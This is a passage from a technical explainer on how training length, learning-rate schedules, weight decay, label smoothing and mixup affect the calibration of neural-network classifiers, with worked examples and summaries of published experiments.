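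*Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025), a study of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, finds that weight decay affects confidence essentially through the last layer. It uses weaker decay there to correct underconfidence.

The learning rate changes the speed of the growth but doesn't limit how far it can go. When steps are small, training length is best measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, as Wu and colleagues do, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same confidence. A schedule that lowers the rate can nearly stop the weights from changing. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.1, the single weight above is 4.57. Another 1,000 steps at that rate would raise it to 5.28, but 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001 would raise it only to 4.58. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor measure of how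 much confidence could have grown.

### Why accuracy can run ahead of confidence

Early in training, a model can learn to predict the right class before its logits are large. A linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every example, so its error is the same size on every example. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of the average input, computed after flipping the sign of the inputs in one class. This direction is often already useful, whatever the size of the step. After one step, the single-weight classifier classifies about 90% of new examples correctly, with a confidence of 51%.

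D'Amico and colleagues analysed this phase for linear classifiers that learn noise-free labels. When the weight norm is small, minimising log loss gives the same averaging rule, known as Hebbian learning. As the norm grows, test error falls to a minimum that matches the best possible predictor, then rises as the weights approach the direction of ŵ. Their deep networks were similar in that the relation between test error and norm was initially the same for small and large training sets, and the curves separated only later.

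As in the Gaussian model, accuracy has this head start only if the initial logits are small. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, showed that the size of the initial logits and the softmax temperature strongly affect early learning. Even with small initial logits, the head start may be short, because the logits can grow quickly once the direction is useful.

### A two-class example with mistakes

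Real test examples have different margins, and rescaling their logits affects log loss and confidence differently. Suppose that 90% of the test examples have a margin of 2 and the other 10% have a margin of −1. For comparison, suppose that every training example has a margin of 2. Multiplying all logits by a common factor gives:

| Factor | Test accuracy | Mean test confidence | Signed gap | Test log loss | Training log loss |
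|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 72% | −0.18 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 90% | 87% | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 90% | 97% | +0.07 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 90% | 99.8% | +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |

The test loss first falls, because larger logits reduce the loss on the many correct predictions more than they increase it on the few wrong ones. It is lowest when the logits are scaled by a factor of about 1.5, then rises because the loss on a confident mistake grows almost in proportion to the logits. Mean confidence overtakes accuracy earlier, at a factor of about 1.2. Between these two points, the model is overconfident on average while its test loss is still falling. The training loss falls at every step, so it can't be used to detect this overconfidence.

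### The calibration generalization gap

As the logits grow, the model becomes calibrated on its training data and overconfident on new data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, treated these as two separate quantities:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. The inequality is plain arithmetic and always holds. They added two claims based on experiments:

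- Networks trained with log loss have a training ECE close to zero in most settings, even while they still make many training errors.
- The calibration generalization gap is at most the ordinary generalization gap, |test error − training error|.

Together, the claims imply that test ECE is at most about as large as the ordinary generalization gap. For example, a network with 2% training error and 10% test error should have a test ECE of at most about 0.08. Carrell and colleagues did not prove either claim, and they state that neither is universally true.

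In the two-class example, training ECE falls from 0.27 to almost zero as the factor rises from 0.5 to 4. The difference between test and training ECE grows from 0.04 to 0.10, and 0.10 is also the difference between the test and training error rates. If a network that fits all its training labels trains forever, its confidence approaches 100% everywhere, so its test ECE converges to its test error.

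Their main experiment separated the effect of repeating data from the effect of training longer. They trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of synthetic images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. One run trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. The other received 10,000 new images in each epoch, so it saw a million images once each. The two runs had similar test ECE until about batch 500. After that, test ECE rose in the run with repeated images and stayed low in the run with new ones.

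In the repeated run, both training and test ECE were below 0.05 early on, although test error was above 20%. By batch 992, the model gave most predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more, and test ECE was rising while test error was still falling. At the end of training, training error and training ECE were near zero, and test ECE was close to test error. Carrell and colleagues found that the second claim also held throughout training for several convolutional and non-convolutional architectures, and in a ten-class version of the task.

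These results support the explanation for why repetition causes overconfidence, but they weaken the idea that short training makes a model clearly underconfident, because the early checkpoints were well calibrated despite being inaccurate. One likely reason is the balance described earlier, in which log loss limits the scale of a model's logits as long as the model makes training mistakes.

The first claim depends on the training method. Carrell and colleagues used log loss, very little or no weight decay, and no data augmentation. The single-weight classifier with λ = 0.1 has a training accuracy of 100% and a confidence of 84%, so its training ECE is 0.16. Networks trained with squared error can also be badly underconfident on their training data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports a training ECE that rises before it falls, even with log loss.

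### What margins can guarantee

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* offers a proved bound in place of an empirical one. For a classifier with K classes, on any distribution of data,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of exp(−m)

where m is the margin of each example. The paper's main version uses the smallest margin within a small distance of each input, which makes the bound weaker. The proof has three steps:

1. ECE is at most the average of |correct − confidence|, because errors within a bin can cancel but cannot add up to more than this.
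2. For each example, |correct − confidence| is at most 1 − p_y. The two are equal if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the confidence belongs to another class and cannot exceed everything that the true class leaves over.
3. The softmax formula gives 1 − p_y ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−m).

The third step is very loose for wrong predictions because the left side can never exceed 1, while the right side grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative. With ten classes, suppose that 1% of the examples have a margin of −3 and all the others have margins so large that they contribute nothing. The bound is then 9 × 0.01 × exp(3), or about 1.81, even though these examples can add at most 0.01 to the true ECE. Since ECE can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative.

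The bound can rise even as calibration error falls. In the two-class example, as the factor goes from 1 to 4, the bound rises from 0.39 to 5.5 while test ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.10. The theorem therefore cannot show that a classifier with test errors is badly calibrated, or whether its confidence is too high or too low.

The average of exp(−m), where m is the margin, is much more informative about ECE on training data that the model classifies entirely correctly. Every bin then has an accuracy of 100%, so ECE is the average of 1 − confidence, regardless of the binning. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* proves that, with K classes, this ECE lies between 1/K and K − 1 times the average of exp(−m). With ten classes and every margin equal to 5, training ECE must be between about 0.0007 and 0.061. If every margin is 10, it is at most about 0.0004.

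Growing margins therefore force training ECE towards zero, but they don't guarantee the same for new examples. In the paper's experiments, the optimizer Muon produced unusually large training margins and brought training ECE close to zero, while test ECE stayed high.

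## Experiments that follow one training run from start to finish

If training on the same examples keeps enlarging a network's logits, then over one long run its confidence should start below its accuracy and later rise above it. Researchers test this by measuring both on held-out data after every epoch. Most of their curves show confidence growing too high late in training. The curves show less about the early part, and in several of the runs the learning rate dropped partway through.

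### Log loss rises after a learning-rate cut

In an influential early experiment on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw test log loss rise late in training while test error kept falling. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. Both measures dropped immediately after the first cut, and then log loss began to rise. They concluded that the network's gain in accuracy had come with a loss of good probabilities. However, their curve shows only error and log loss, so it is indirect evidence about calibration.

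Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 350 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. After each epoch, they measured ECE on the test set and averaged log loss separately over correctly and incorrectly classified images.

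Test log loss and ECE both rose after the cut at epoch 150. The rise in log loss came entirely from misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The network's probabilities became more concentrated on one class throughout training, whether or not that class was correct.

Part of the rise in average loss among misclassified images could come from a change in which images are misclassified. As accuracy improves, the images still misclassified tend to be the hardest ones, so the group's average loss can rise even if no prediction gets worse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average loss over all test images rose too.

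Four checkpoints from the run show how far calibration and accuracy diverged:

| Epoch | Reason for choosing it | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | Lowest ECE on validation data | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| 153 | Lowest log loss on validation data | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| 344 | Lowest error on validation data | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| 350 | End of training | 4.95% | 4.35% |

At epoch 151, ECE was about a quarter of the test error. By the end of training it was almost as large as the test error, as in Carrell and colleagues' run with repeated images. Another measurement shows that this calibration error was overconfidence. A ResNet-50 trained in this way gave 96% of the test images a confidence of at least 99%, but it classified only 96.7% of those images correctly.

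The appendix of *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* shows the same process on the training images. Between epochs 100 and 350, nearly all of them moved into the highest confidence bin (96% to 100%). As expected from the gradient of log loss, this continued after epoch 300, when the network already classified every training image correctly.

### Did growing weights cause the rise?

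To test whether larger weights were responsible, Mukhoti and colleagues trained three more networks with focal loss. This loss multiplies each example's log loss by (1 − p_y)^γ, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class and γ is a positive constant. An example therefore has little influence on training once the network gives its true class a high probability.

At first, the last layer's weights were smaller under log loss than under focal loss. They became larger than the focal-loss weights between epochs 150 and 250, while the log-loss network was becoming miscalibrated. Its test log loss rose strongly, but the focal-loss networks' test log loss stayed low.

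The timing supports the explanation based on growing weights, but logits depend on the features entering the last layer as well as on that layer's weights. These features were larger under log loss throughout training. Neither measurement separates the effect of larger weights from other differences between the two losses.

A much simpler model in the appendix, a logistic regression with two weights, comes closer to doing so. It was trained on 4,000 points after a tenth of the labels were flipped. Log loss and focal loss led to the same boundary between the classes, but log loss produced much larger weights. The model trained with log loss was also more than 90% confident in nearly all of its mistakes. This shows that weights can grow without changing the predicted classes, but it is weak evidence of overconfidence, because with a tenth of the labels flipped, the right confidence for a point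 far from the boundary is 90%.

### A graph network that passes from underconfident to overconfident

The results from the image experiments begin at a point where calibration is already good. A training run on a different dataset, Cora, shows an underconfident phase before calibration becomes good. Cora contains 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, and a graph neural network assigns each paper to one of seven topics using its words and those of the papers connected to it. Only about 140 of the papers have labels during training.

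Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, followed a four-layer network of this kind and drew reliability diagrams at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. The run had three phases:

| Epochs | Test accuracy and log loss | Test ECE | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 150 | Levelling off | Still improving | Too low |
| 200 to 300 | Nearly constant | Lowest | Passing from too low to too high |
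| 300 to 400 | Nearly constant | Rising to 7.8% | Too high |

Most of the change in confidence came after accuracy had stopped improving, as with the single-weight classifier in the previous section, which learned the right classes long before its confidence matched its accuracy. Liu and colleagues report no learning-rate cut in this run that could explain the change.

Log loss stayed nearly constant while ECE rose to 7.8% because log loss responds only weakly to moderate errors in confidence. Suppose a two-class model is right 80% of the time and has the same confidence in every prediction. Raising that confidence from 80% to 87.8% creates an ECE of 7.8% but increases log loss only from 0.50 to 0.52. Confidence can therefore keep changing while validation loss stays flat.

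Liu and colleagues then repeated the run with weight decay of 0.00075 instead of 0.0005. ECE reached its lowest value as before but then stayed there, so the overconfident phase disappeared. This fits the idea that weight decay limits how confident the network can become. Here the limit happened to be close to the network's accuracy on new data, but this is a single comparison on one small data set, and the same setting could easily be too weak or too strong elsewhere.

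Most users would not see the overconfident phase. Liu and colleagues tested five types of graph network on three citation data sets, using the training settings from each network's original publication, and all five were underconfident on all three data sets. On Cora, the most basic type had an average accuracy of 81% and an ECE of 23.5%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 58%. Some of the networks became overconfident when training continued without early stopping. Liu and colleagues concluded that whether a network is underconfident or overconfident depends on its training settings as well as its architecture.

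Early stopping does not explain every case of underconfidence. One of the five types is a linear model, which Liu and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 epochs with a tuned amount of weight decay. On Citeseer, a citation data set with six topics, the model was right 72% of the time but had an ECE of 54%. By the same calculation, its mean confidence was about 19%, barely above the 17% it would get if it gave all six topics the same probability. Either the number of epochs or the weight decay could have kept its logits small.

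### Image classifiers with an early minimum in ECE

More recent work extends the image experiments to other architectures. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, report that calibration is best early in training, and that later epochs add little accuracy while making ECE much worse. They use an early checkpoint as a reference for correcting confidence later in training. Their main example is a ResNet-50 that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and they compare three of its checkpoints:

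| Epoch | Accuracy | ECE | Low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three | Many, with the classes still poorly separated |
| 60 | Higher | Lowest in the run | Mostly near the boundaries between classes |
| 200 | Highest of the three | Higher than at epoch 60 | Almost none |

An earlier checkpoint is not always better calibrated, since ECE was higher at epoch 40 than at the end of training, at epoch 200. Xie and colleagues do not say whether the network was overconfident or underconfident at epoch 40. The many low-confidence images might suggest underconfidence, but the network also made more mistakes at that stage. A mean confidence of 75%, for instance, would be too low for a network with 80% accuracy and too high for one with 70%.

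The signed gap at epoch 40 would help to show whether the scores are too low, as would the split into overconfident and underconfident parts that Berta and colleagues proposed in *V-ECE*. Without either measurement, the high ECE at epoch 40 is evidence that short training can produce unreliable scores, but not that it makes them too low.

The direction is clearer later in the run. Xie and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images into a "certain" and an "uncertain" group based on their confidence at epoch 60. Confidence stayed high in the certain group, and in the uncertain group it rose to nearly the same level. Some increase was likely anyway, because an image can land in the uncertain group through an unusually low score at that one checkpoint, but this effect alone would hardly make the two groups converge.

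At the end of training, ECE averaged 3.4% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with an accuracy of 94.6%. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 9.2%, with an accuracy of 76.8%.

### Training time and learning rate change together

These curves seem to show that calibration gets worse once training has gone on for long enough. But in the image experiments that trained networks from scratch, the turning point coincides with the first cut in the learning rate:

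| Experiment | First cut | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 110-layer network, CIFAR-100 | Epoch 250 | Test log loss rises after epoch 250 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Epoch 150 | Lowest validation ECE at epoch 151 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Epoch 60 | Lowest validation ECE at epoch 60 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | Epoch 40 | Early checkpoint chosen at epoch 40 |

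Xie and colleagues used validation data to choose their early checkpoints on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. When the learning-rate cut moved from epoch 60 to epoch 40, so did the chosen checkpoint.

The two runs of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 both used 45,000 training images, batches of 128 images and a starting learning rate of 0.1. ECE was lowest after about 21,000 updates in Xie and colleagues' run and after about 53,000 in Mukhoti and colleagues' run. If the number of updates alone determined when calibration starts to get worse, these two points should have been similar. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the learning-rate cuts differed in size and other settings may have differed too. Still, it suggests that when calibration starts to get worse depends more on when the learning rate is cut than on how many epochs came before.

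Mukhoti and colleagues picked epoch 151 because it had the lowest validation ECE of the whole run, so none of the 150 checkpoints before the cut was better calibrated by that measure. Good calibration was therefore not simply a feature of the early epochs that later training destroyed. The cut seems to have briefly improved calibration, which then deteriorated.

In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, ECE rose from 1.69% to 4.35% after the first cut to the learning rate, although only 7% of the training remained, measured by the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The cut must therefore have done more than slow the growth of the weights, an effect that might be expected to protect calibration.

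The randomness of training on small batches is one plausible explanation. With a large learning rate, each batch moves the weights a long way, and the network keeps making some mistakes on its training images. These mistakes limit the size of the logits. After a cut in the learning rate, the network can settle and fit nearly all of its training images, which removes that limit. Accuracy on new images improves at the same time, as it did in all of these runs. If this explanation is right, overconfidence comes from fitting the training data, and the learning-rate schedule determines when that happens. None of the three papers tests this explanation by changing the timing of the cut while keeping everything else fixed.

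### A vision transformer with smooth decay

Xie and colleagues also tracked a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly without any sudden cuts. At time t of a run of length T, the rate is

η(t) = η₀ · (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

where η₀ is the starting rate. The decline is very slow at first. After 5% of the run the rate is still 99% of its starting value, and after a quarter of the run it is 85%.

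On CIFAR-100, the transformer's ECE also reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Xie and colleagues used epoch 5 as the transformer's early checkpoint. By the end of training, its ECE was 9.6% and its error rate was 12.4%. Calibration can therefore get worse during training without a sudden cut.

The run does not fully separate the effect of training time from that of the learning rate, because the rate fell throughout. A run with a constant learning rate would be a cleaner test of training time. Unlike the ResNet runs, this one started with a transformer already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so its fifth epoch on CIFAR-100 is not comparable to the fifth epoch of a network that starts untrained. Xie and colleagues also used no weight decay, so no penalty limited the growth of the weights.

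### Five optimisers and the curvature of the loss

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* follows calibration more closely, in a network small enough to allow frequent and expensive measurements. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units each and learns to classify CIFAR-10 images. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* compares five optimisers, each at four learning rates:

- gradient descent, which uses all the training data for every update
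- stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches
- AdamW, which adapts the size of the update for each weight
- Muon, which evens out the size of the update across directions
- SAM, which favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss

Under all five, training ECE began near zero, rose, and then fell. An untrained network that gives every class about the same probability is well calibrated, so a low ECE at the start doesn't mean the network classifies well.

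Late in training, once a network classifies every training image correctly, training ECE can fall only if confidence on those images rises towards 100%. The same rise in confidence can make the network overconfident on new images, as in the two-class example of the previous section.

The sign of the error during the earlier rise is less certain because the curves show only ECE. Accuracy may have exceeded confidence, as in the graph network.

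### Does calibration follow curvature?

The main claim of *Too Sharp, Too Sure* is that ECE follows the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in the direction where it bends most. Curvature affects whether training is stable. If the loss along one direction is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. When λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In practice, curvature tends to rise until it nears this limit, where the updates start to oscillate, and often falls again towards the end of training. Training ECE peaked at around the same time as curvature.

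The correlations between ECE and curvature over the course of training, averaged over the four learning rates, were:

| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| SGD | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| AdamW | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 ± 0.26 | −0.10 ± 0.28 |
| SAM | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

On training data, the link held for every optimiser. On test data, it was almost perfect for three of them, but for AdamW and Muon the values were hardly distinguishable from zero given their spread. From the training data alone, the Muon network would have seemed to be getting better calibrated, although its test ECE stayed high.

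Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. ECE and curvature each rise and fall smoothly once, and any two curves of that shape will correlate strongly if they peak at about the same time. Changing the curvature directly is a better test of whether it drives calibration.

Results from two of the optimisers in the study count against a simple causal link between curvature and calibration. SAM kept curvature lower than gradient descent and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar height. BulkSGD, a variant of SGD, removes the part of each update that points in the most sharply curved directions. It made curvature rise into the thousands, yet its training ECE peaked lower and fell faster. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* concludes that how an optimiser moves through steep directions matters more for training calibration than how flat the loss is where it ends up.

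In a separate experiment with a 20-layer network, training ECE was again a poor predictor of test ECE. SGD, AdamW, Muon and SAM all reached a training accuracy of at least 99.5% and a training ECE of at most 0.006, but their test ECE ranged from 0.020 for SAM to 0.081 for SGD. Muon's test ECE (0.065) was close to AdamW's (0.061), so Muon's poor test calibration in the smaller network may not be typical. All of these results come from small image classifiers.

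### An early checkpoint is not a short training run

Tracking a single run can show the order of events. The network that Mukhoti and colleagues trained became less well calibrated while its test error was still falling, so a loss of accuracy cannot have caused the change. The graph network's accuracy levelled off before its confidence rose to match, which rules out the idea that confidence can become too high only after accuracy starts to decline.

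The order of events in a training run does not show what caused them, because many things change at the same time. Between epochs 150 and 350, Mukhoti and colleagues' network made 200 more passes through the data, trained at lower learning rates, fitted the last of its training images and acquired larger weights in its last layer. Any of these changes could have contributed to its overconfidence, and some may be consequences of others.

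An early checkpoint also doesn't show how a planned shorter run would turn out. At epoch 100, Mukhoti and colleagues' network was still training at a learning rate of 0.1, before either of its two rate cuts. A 100-epoch run with the same proportions would cut the rate at about epochs 43 and 71 and finish at 0.001. Both networks would have seen every image 100 times, but only the one from the shorter run would have had time to settle at lower learning rates. It might fit more of the training data and be more accurate, and its confidence could be higher or lower relative to that accuracy, so the shorter run would have to be trained to find out.

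## Experiments that compare short, long and strongly regularised training

The better way to test schedule length is to train separate runs of different planned lengths, each of which completes its own schedule. The data, model and regularisation should stay the same. An early checkpoint of a long run can't replace a short run, because only the short run has fully lowered its learning rate by that point.

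Short and long runs can share their first part if the learning rate stays constant for long enough. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, lowering the rate only in the last fifth of the run. They also made branches that lowered the rate earlier and ended at 30 and 60 epochs. Until it splits from the long run, each branch is the same as a run planned to be short. A cosine schedule doesn't allow this sharing, because the planned length affects the rate from the start.

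### A text classifier with too few update steps

The clearest evidence that short training can cause severe underconfidence comes from an unintended effect of a training schedule. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained text model, on different numbers of labelled examples. Each run lasted 20 epochs for up to 500 labels and 5 epochs above that, with a minimum of 500 update steps, so the model got 640 steps with 500 labels but only 500 steps with 1,000 labels.

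Two of their five data sets contain requests to a digital assistant, which the model sorts by intent, such as setting an alarm. CLINC150 has 150 intents and HWU64 has 64. For each test request, the model chose from a fixed group of 18 to 22 intents that included the right one, so spreading its confidence evenly would give each intent about 5%. The table gives averages over five runs. Iqbal and colleagues report ECE as a difference from that of a commercial model called Jev, so Jev's own ECE has been added back to get the values here. The step counts for 2,500 or more labels are calculated from the rule and the batch size of 16.

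| Data set | Labels | Steps | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 500 | 640 | 24.9% | 57.0% | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| CLINC150 | 1,000 | 500 | 15.4% | 54.9% | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| CLINC150 | 2,500 | 785 | 31.7% | 82.0% | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| CLINC150 | 5,000 | 1,565 | 93.4% | 96.8% | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| CLINC150 | 14,939 (all) | 4,670 | 99.2% | 98.1% | +0.01 | 0.01 |
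| HWU64 | 500 | 640 | 59.4% | 75.8% | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| HWU64 | 1,000 | 500 | 42.6% | 73.6% | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| HWU64 | 2,500 | 785 | 75.5% | 89.2% | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| HWU64 | 5,000 | 1,565 | 96.6% | 93.7% | +0.03 | 0.04 |
| HWU64 | 7,871 (all) | 2,460 | 97.4% | 94.6% | +0.03 | 0.04 |

With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, the model was right 82% of the time but had a mean confidence of 32%. For the underconfident models, ECE almost equals the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so nearly all of their bins must be underconfident.

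The step from 500 to 1,000 labels is the most informative comparison because the number of labels doubled while the number of updates fell. Underconfidence grew on both data sets, and accuracy fell slightly. If a shortage of labels had caused the underconfidence, doubling the labels should have reduced it. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the schedule probably undertrained the model at these sizes.

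More training steps did not always narrow the gap between accuracy and confidence. On CLINC150, going from 1,000 to 2,500 labels raised the number of steps from 500 to about 785 and doubled the mean confidence, but accuracy rose by even more. Accuracy can rise faster than confidence when the logits start small, as in the linear models of the earlier sections.

With only 100 labels, the model did very badly on CLINC150, but its ECE was about 0.04 because its low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy. The model became severely underconfident only after it had learned something useful.

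How many steps are too few depends on the task and the starting point. On a three-class set of financial news sentences, DeBERTa was overconfident among its high scores after about 970 steps on the full training data. The same schedule caused no such problem for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model that could already do the intent task fairly well. With a small set of added weights trained on 2,500 CLINC150 labels, its ECE was about 0.015, compared with 0.50 for DeBERTa.

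These runs still don't isolate the effect of schedule length, because the number of labels changed along with the number of steps. Iqbal and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best Macro-F1, which averages classification quality over the classes and doesn't depend on confidence scores.

A later repeat of the experiment allowed up to 20 epochs of training, within limits of 500 and 2,000 steps, and stopped early when Macro-F1 no longer improved. It set aside a fifth of the labels for choosing the checkpoint and other settings, which left fewer examples for training. Even so, Macro-F1 with 1,000 labels rose from 51.5 to 77.4 on CLINC150 and from 66.8 to 87.3 on HWU64.

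The rerun suggests that the first schedule was too short, but it changed both the schedule and the selection procedure, so it can't show how much each contributed. The reported gains are also in Macro-F1, which doesn't show whether the underconfidence disappeared. A direct test would keep the 1,000 labels and the selection rule fixed, vary only the number of steps, and report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

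### Few labels and few steps are different conditions

A model trained on very few labels can be overconfident. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya on between 5% and 100% of a pool of 2,818 examples written by a language model and tested it on 1,065 new examples from the same source. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it.

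The smallest run had only 12 updates, far fewer than any of the DeBERTa runs, yet it was not underconfident. One likely reason is that Laya had already learned this kind of task and was right 69% of the time before fine-tuning. The training software also held out a tenth of the examples and used them to refit the model's temperatures. With 5% of the data, that was only 14 examples. The reported gaps therefore reflect both the training and an imprecise temperature correction.

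Khan and Misri also trained the smaller sets for about as many updates as the full set. These extra runs separate the number of labels from the number of steps:

| Examples | Epochs | Updates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 0.206 |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 0.053 |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 0.131 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 0.070 |

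Training on the same 143 examples for 54 epochs instead of 4 tripled ECE, and the gain in accuracy was small enough that it could be due to chance. Among the three runs with about 160 updates, ECE was higher when the model trained on fewer examples and repeated them more often. This agrees with the earlier comparison by Carrell and colleagues, in which calibration got worse when training repeated images but not when it used new ones.

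The comparison at a fixed number of examples tests schedule length more directly than the DeBERTa study does, although each of the longer runs used only one random seed. Khan and Misri report ECE for these runs but not the signed gap. The model was probably overconfident, given how often it saw the same examples.

### Label smoothing and mixup can keep confidence too low

A fully trained model can be underconfident because its training targets ask for less than full confidence. Label smoothing mixes each training label with a uniform distribution over the K classes. With smoothing strength α, the target probability is

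1 − α + α/K for the true class, and α/K for every other class

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class has a target of 0.91 and each other class has a target of 0.01. With these targets, log loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, instead of at an infinite margin. Longer training brings the model's confidence on its training examples closer to 91%, but confidence above 91% increases the loss. If the model has similar confidence on new examples and classifies 95% of them correctly, its signed gap is about −0.04.

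The single-weight classifier described earlier shows how the smoothing strength determines the final error. It is right on every training example and on 90% of new ones, and with two classes its confidence settles at 1 − α/2:

| Smoothing strength α | Final confidence | Signed gap on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% | approaches +0.10 |
| 0.1 | 95% | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 80% | −0.10 |

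Hanselle and colleagues prove an exact version of this effect for a linear classifier trained with squared error on labels of −1 and 1. Smoothing multiplies all its weights by 1 − α, which shrinks the outputs without changing the predicted classes. In terms of the Gaussian model, smoothing changes the norm but not the skill. Deep networks don't follow this rule exactly.

In an earlier experiment, Pearce (2021, *Adaptive confidence calibration*) trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-100 with three smoothing strengths. The network was overconfident without smoothing, well calibrated at 0.05 and clearly underconfident at 0.1. The best strength also varied with the architecture and the data set, and Pearce warned that researchers often used a default value without checking it.

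Mixup also softens the targets, but it changes the inputs as well. It blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportions:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ is random. If it is 0.7, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If λ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the larger share averages 0.75. With ten equally common classes, one pair in ten shares a class and keeps a target of 1, so the largest target averages 0.775.

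This average does not limit confidence on unblended images, because the network could learn to be less confident only on blends. But the lower confidence can carry over to unblended images, which rarely or never appear in training. For example, if the network's mean confidence on them were 85% and its accuracy 95%, its signed gap would be −0.10.

Mixup has much less effect on some simple models. Hanselle and colleagues show that it leaves the solution of linear least squares unchanged if the model has an intercept. They also give a small logistic regression example in which mixup does change the solution, but solving it shows that confidence falls only from the correct 75% to about 74.8%. Mixup's effect therefore depends on the model and the loss, not only on the softened targets.

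Wrong training labels can have an effect similar to smoothing. If a share p of the labels changes at random to other classes, the average target for the true class falls to 1 − p. In Khan and Misri's full-length runs, such noise turned Laya's overconfidence into underconfidence, with a signed gap of −0.05 at 10% noise, −0.12 at 20% and −0.24 at 40%. The test labels stayed unchanged, but the examples used to refit the temperatures also had wrong labels, so the wrong training targets may not explain the whole shift.

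### Telling regularisation from a short schedule

Test scores alone may not be enough to tell why a model is underconfident. Without smoothing, the single-weight classifier has a confidence of about 69% after 20 steps. With a very strong smoothing of 0.62, its confidence settles at 69%. Both versions have the same weight and a signed gap of −0.21, but further training raises only the unsmoothed version's confidence, which moves towards 100%.

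Separate runs can distinguish these causes:

- Train a new model for longer with the same regularisation. If the short schedule was the cause, confidence should rise relative to accuracy.
- Train a new model for the same length without label smoothing or mixup. If the underconfidence disappears, the regularisation was probably responsible.

A flat training loss doesn't rule out a short schedule, because a learning rate close to zero also flattens it. If a ten-class model trained with label smoothing of α = 0.1 classifies all the original training examples correctly and its confidence on them stays near 91% in longer runs, it has reached the limit set by smoothing. A successful temperature correction would not identify the cause, since a temperature below 1 raises the scores whether a short schedule or smoothing lowered them.

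The two causes can also act together, and strong weight decay produces a similar plateau. On HWU64, Iqbal and colleagues' logistic regression was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.098, despite a Macro-F1 of 0.90. The penalty on its weights is a more plausible cause than too few training steps, because the solver for logistic regression normally runs until the weights converge.

### Comparing methods at one fixed length

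The apparent benefit of regularisation can depend on how long the unregularised model trains. Hanselle and colleagues ran a pilot study on CIFAR-10 in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They measured how much mixup reduced classification error on correctly labelled images compared with ordinary training:

| Training length | Reduction in error from mixup |
|---|---|
| 60 epochs | 1.8 percentage points |
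| 120 epochs | 5.9 percentage points |
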